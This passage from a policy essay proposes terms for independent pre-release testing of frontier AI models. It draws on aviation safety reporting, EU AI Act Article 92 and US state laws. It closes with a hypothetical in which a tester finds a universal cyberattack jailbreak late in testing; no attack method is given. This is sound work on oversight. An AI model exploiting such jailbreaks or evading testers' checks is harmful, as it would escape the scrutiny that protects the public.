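NASA also doesn't depend on any particular pilot, because it loses only a few reports if one stops filing them. UK AISI would lose a large part of what it studies if OpenAI stopped cooperating.

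Labs also have less to gain from immunity than pilots do. Pilots file reports partly because doing so can protect them from having the FAA suspend their licence, but American labs need no licence to release a model and have few rules to break.

Finally, pilots report past events that were usually unintentional. The aviation waiver would not cover a lab that learns of a flaw before release and ships the model anyway, because that choice is deliberate.

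Because of these differences, labs and testers can't copy aviation's whole system, but they could adopt several of its terms, along with some that aviation lacks.

### Settle publication before the test

If a tester waits for the results before deciding whether to publish, the lab can pressure it while it decides. A contract that requires publication in advance gives the lab less reason to see a harsh report as hostile, and makes it harder for a threat in the last week of testing to change what is published.

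The contract should list what the tester will always publish, such as the dates, the model version, the level of access and any tests left unfinished. It should also list what the lab may remove, such as trade secrets and instructions for a working attack, and set a date for disclosing flaws. Under its 2026 agreement with OpenAI, METR could already describe the scope and terms of its work.

Someone also has to settle disputes over redactions. In her markup of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan recommends an adjudicator for disputes over the labs' own transparency reports. She also recommends filing a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator so that officials can check that nothing important is missing. The same arrangement would suit a tester's reports.

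Some labs will refuse these terms, and a lab that suspects its model will do badly has the most reason to. The tester would lose some access, but at least the refusal would come before the tester had a result it might soften.

### Offer every lab the same contract

CAISI's agreements are unpublished, so a lab can ask for terms that allow less disclosure than its competitors' terms do, and a tester anxious for access may agree. A published standard contract would make such favours visible.

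With so few labs, though, each one can hold out for better terms. If the tester negotiates the contract with all of them, it may end up with whatever the most reluctant lab will accept. Officials could instead write the terms after asking the public for comments. Khan similarly argues that open consultation on the binding rules in OpenAI's plan helps prevent capture when those rules are revised.

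An evaluator can give every lab the same terms and still test some models more than others. A company that publishes its model's weights can't recall them, for instance, so its model may need more testing before release. Any lab releasing weights would then get the same extra scrutiny.

### Keep the tester away from the rewards

Pilots trusted NASA because it couldn't punish them. CAISI, by contrast, belongs to a department that promotes American business and imposed the export controls on Anthropic, so a lab can reasonably wonder who will use what it tells the testers.

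Executive Order 14409 also concentrates power in the NSA's director, who sets the threshold for a covered model and, as the Federation of American Scientists reads the order, decides which models meet it. The federation objects that no outside party with the right expertise could catch a mistake.

A separate tester could adapt NASA's stamped strip to help a lab obtain benefits without judging the lab. The tester could issue a receipt stating that the lab had supplied a particular version of its model, with safeguards off, for a given number of days. Other agencies could require the receipt before offering security briefings or a place in the trusted-partner scheme. Because the lab would benefit from taking the test regardless of the results, it would have less reason to pressure the tester.

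A receipt wouldn't suit every decision. An agency that wants to buy a model needs to know whether the model is safe, and should do its own checks. Findings of danger must also reach officials who can act on them, so the contract would need an exception like aviation's rule on accidents. The level of danger that triggers the exception would be defined before the test starts.

### Assign the evaluators and pool the money

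Private AI evaluators could be assigned to labs at random and paid from a central pool, like pollution auditors under Gujarat's reformed system. If five labs each released four major models a year and testing each model cost $500,000, the pool would need $10 million a year. That is as much as CAISI's whole allocation, but a tiny sum for the labs.

Large AI developers in Illinois must pay proportional fees to cover the cost of running the state's new safety law, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The state could charge for audits the same way and choose the auditors itself, but under the law, labs hire their own.

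Random assignment works best with many qualified evaluators, and there are few in AI. Some may also work for a lab's competitors. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a middle option, using federally funded research and development centres. Outside organisations run these centres, which work mainly for the government. The federation's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by the non-profit MITRE. The centres would assess models for the order's classified scheme, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

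The federation argues that the centres would be independent because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for funding. The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Defense Department contracts. The federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but considers this manageable.

Time may be harder to find than money. If handing over the model and briefing a second team took five days, that would use a sixth of the order's 30-day maximum. The centres would also be independent of the labs but not of the government, so the proposal protects better against capture by labs than against political control. A centre that depends on the Defense Department for its work might hesitate to contradict the NSA, which is part of that department.

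### Register every test

A public register would list each test when it begins, with the lab, the tester, the model version and the type of access. The tester would later add whether the test was finished and where to find the results. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason, so that a study with disappointing results can't disappear unnoticed.

Confidentiality rules can limit what government auditors find out, as a case from aviation shows. In 2006 an engine killed a mechanic in El Paso, and a review committee accepted the pilots' account into a voluntary programme meant to uncover hidden hazards. Auditors wanted to know whether other airlines' committees had also accepted accidents. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) explains that they couldn't count such cases because confidentiality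 rules kept them from seeing the airlines' records and the FAA had no national figures. They could only criticise the El Paso decision.

A register might tell competitors and thieves that a lab has an important new model. To prevent this, the tester could seal each entry until the model's release, or for six months if the lab never releases it. The register should also record when a lab refuses access, because otherwise a lab could stay off the register by declining every test.

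### Give outsiders a seat

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed adding a public interest group to the relationship between regulator and company, an arrangement they called tripartism. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations, and be able to take legal action if the regulator didn't. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group.

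Adding a third member to a committee helps only if that member wants something different from the other two. The committee in the El Paso case was made up of the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA, and nobody represented passengers or contract mechanics. The union had good reason to protect the pilots. The FAA's representative had once flown for the same airline, and he later passed the airline confidential information about a complaint over the case.

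For AI, that person might come from a hospital network, a consumer group or a university. Classified tests would require someone with a security clearance. A practical version would be a small panel that reads the full reports and may publish a dissent that omits details useful to an attacker. The panel would add some risk of leaks. Labs might also try to fund or befriend the groups that supply its members, so the seats should rotate.

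### Could the law require access?

Most of these terms depend on a lab agreeing to the test. UK AISI, which lost early access for 17 days in 2026, can't compel a lab to take part, but the European Union can.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company is obeying the Act, if documents alone can't settle the question. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model and its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. The request must give reasons and a deadline.

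The power took effect on 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% for refusing access, but the Act's own article on fines puts such refusals under the higher maximum.

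Article 92 doesn't guarantee access before release. It requires no test before launch, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still used only for research, development or prototyping. The Commission can later order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but by then people may have been using it for months.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission also offers companies something in return for signing its code of practice. Signatories can expect more trust, while companies that don't sign, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information.

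Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but none requires a lab to give a government tester a model before release. California's SB 53, already in force, is mainly about disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and that New York now defines large developers by the same threshold as California, $500 million in annual revenue.

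New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, are to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write further rules.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit. But the auditor checks whether the lab complies with its obligations, and could do that without attacking the model. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The starting dates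 in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | In force in December 2026? | What it requires | Government access before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes | Access to a model and its source code when the Commission requests it | Not guaranteed |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Disclosure of safety frameworks and risk assessments | No |
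| New York RAISE Act | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar disclosures and a yearly independent audit | No |

OpenAI's Lehane argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have more resources and can use classified systems. He is probably right about the expertise. But federal testing is voluntary, so if states stay out, no American law will require a test before release.

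### What compulsion may cost

Compulsory reporting may produce more information, but of lower quality. Reynard warns that people who have to report may do so superficially, while volunteers are more likely to want someone to pursue the problem. He ran a voluntary system and offers no measurements, but his warning is plausible for AI. The Commission can demand source code, but it would struggle to make an engineer mention the weakness that worries her most, or to get the weekly meetings and custom systems that OpenAI gave UK AISI.

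Voluntary cooperation can also be superficial, as Southwest's disclosures were, and it can end suddenly. The 2009 audit found that pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways had left their voluntary programme after disputes over how pilots who filed reports were treated.

A law could therefore guarantee a minimum and leave the rest to cooperation. It might require labs to give testers the release version, a version without safeguards and at least 30 days for testing, and require testers to register the test. Labs could volunteer their engineers' time and their own lists of suspected weaknesses. Article 92 leaves some room for this by letting the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before it requests access. The power is four months old, so it is too early to know whether companies will be candid in those talks.

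### What each benefit risks

A compulsory minimum level of access would reduce what testers must offer in return, but labs would still want many of the same benefits. Some of those benefits threaten a tester's independence much less than others.

| Return benefit | Value to the lab | Risk to the tester's independence | Term that limits the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security findings | High for complex attacks, though labs increasingly find flaws themselves | Low, unless the findings stay private for good | Fixed publication date |
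| Tests using classified knowledge | High, with few substitutes | Moderate, because secrecy can hide a lenient test | Register entry and a cleared outside reviewer |
| Threat intelligence | Possibly high, but poorly documented | Moderate, if cooperative labs get warnings first | Warn every lab at risk, tested or not |
| Limits on using test reports in court | Moderate | Moderate, because bad results may stay hidden | Protect the report only, and not if the lab knowingly leaves a flaw open |
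| Damages cap or safe harbour | Potentially tens of millions of dollars a year | High, because a favourable verdict is worth money | Never tie it to the tester's verdict |
| A say in choosing trusted partners | Moderate | Moderate, because officials and labs can trade favours | Published criteria, applied by another agency |
| Government contracts | Small so far for the largest labs | Moderate | Purchasing agency does its own checks |
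| Public praise | Highest just before a launch or share sale | High, because the tester becomes part of the marketing | No quotation unless the tester publishes a summary |
| Influence over test methods | High and long-lasting | High, because labs help define what counts as dangerous | Public comment, with the final decision left to the public body |
| Relief from export controls or other pressure | Very high when a product is offline | High, because the tester's opinion becomes a bargaining chip | Separate agency with published reasons |

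### A serious flaw on day 25

Suppose a lab plans to send a new model to trusted partners on 1 October and gives a government tester access from 1 September. On 25 September the tester finds a universal jailbreak that gets the model to help with nearly every cyberattack the tester asks for.

Under the June 2026 order, a tester that finds a flaw can only report it to the lab. It can't require the lab to delay the release or let it check the repair. A tester that objects too strongly may lose access to the next model. If the lab fixes the flaw in two days and the tester then praises the response, the lab may want to quote that praise.

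The contract terms described above would already have settled most of what happens next. A second member of the team repeats the attack, and the tester gives the lab full details the same day. Because the flaw exceeds a severity level set before the test, the tester also notifies an official at another agency. That official decides whether the government should act, so the tester doesn't have to threaten anyone.

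The lab delivers a repair on 28 September. The tester can quickly confirm that the original attack no longer works, but it also has to look for ways around the repair. Suppose a flaw this well hidden takes 25 days to find on average, with the same chance of success each day. If another such flaw remains, two days of testing have only about an 8% chance of finding it. Fourteen days would raise the chance to about 44%. A clean result on 30 September would therefore be very weak evidence that the repair is sound.

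The contract should therefore give the tester 14 days after any late repair, which would move the release to about 12 October. The order limits the review it establishes to 30 days, so the lab's separate agreement with CAISI would have to provide the extra time.

The tester has no veto, so the lab might release the model on 1 October anyway. The register entry would then become public. It would show that the tester reported a serious flaw on day 25 and had not finished checking the repair, but it wouldn't explain the attack. A fuller report would follow on 24 December, 90 days after the discovery, and would leave out the attack method if it still worked.

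The lab would also risk losing some legal protection. Normally nobody could use the tester's report against the lab in court. But that protection would lapse if the lab released the model knowing that the repair had failed, just as a pilot loses the waiver for a deliberate violation.

Waiting until 12 October gives the lab's competitors an extra 11 days. The lab is much more likely to accept that delay if those competitors have signed the same contract.
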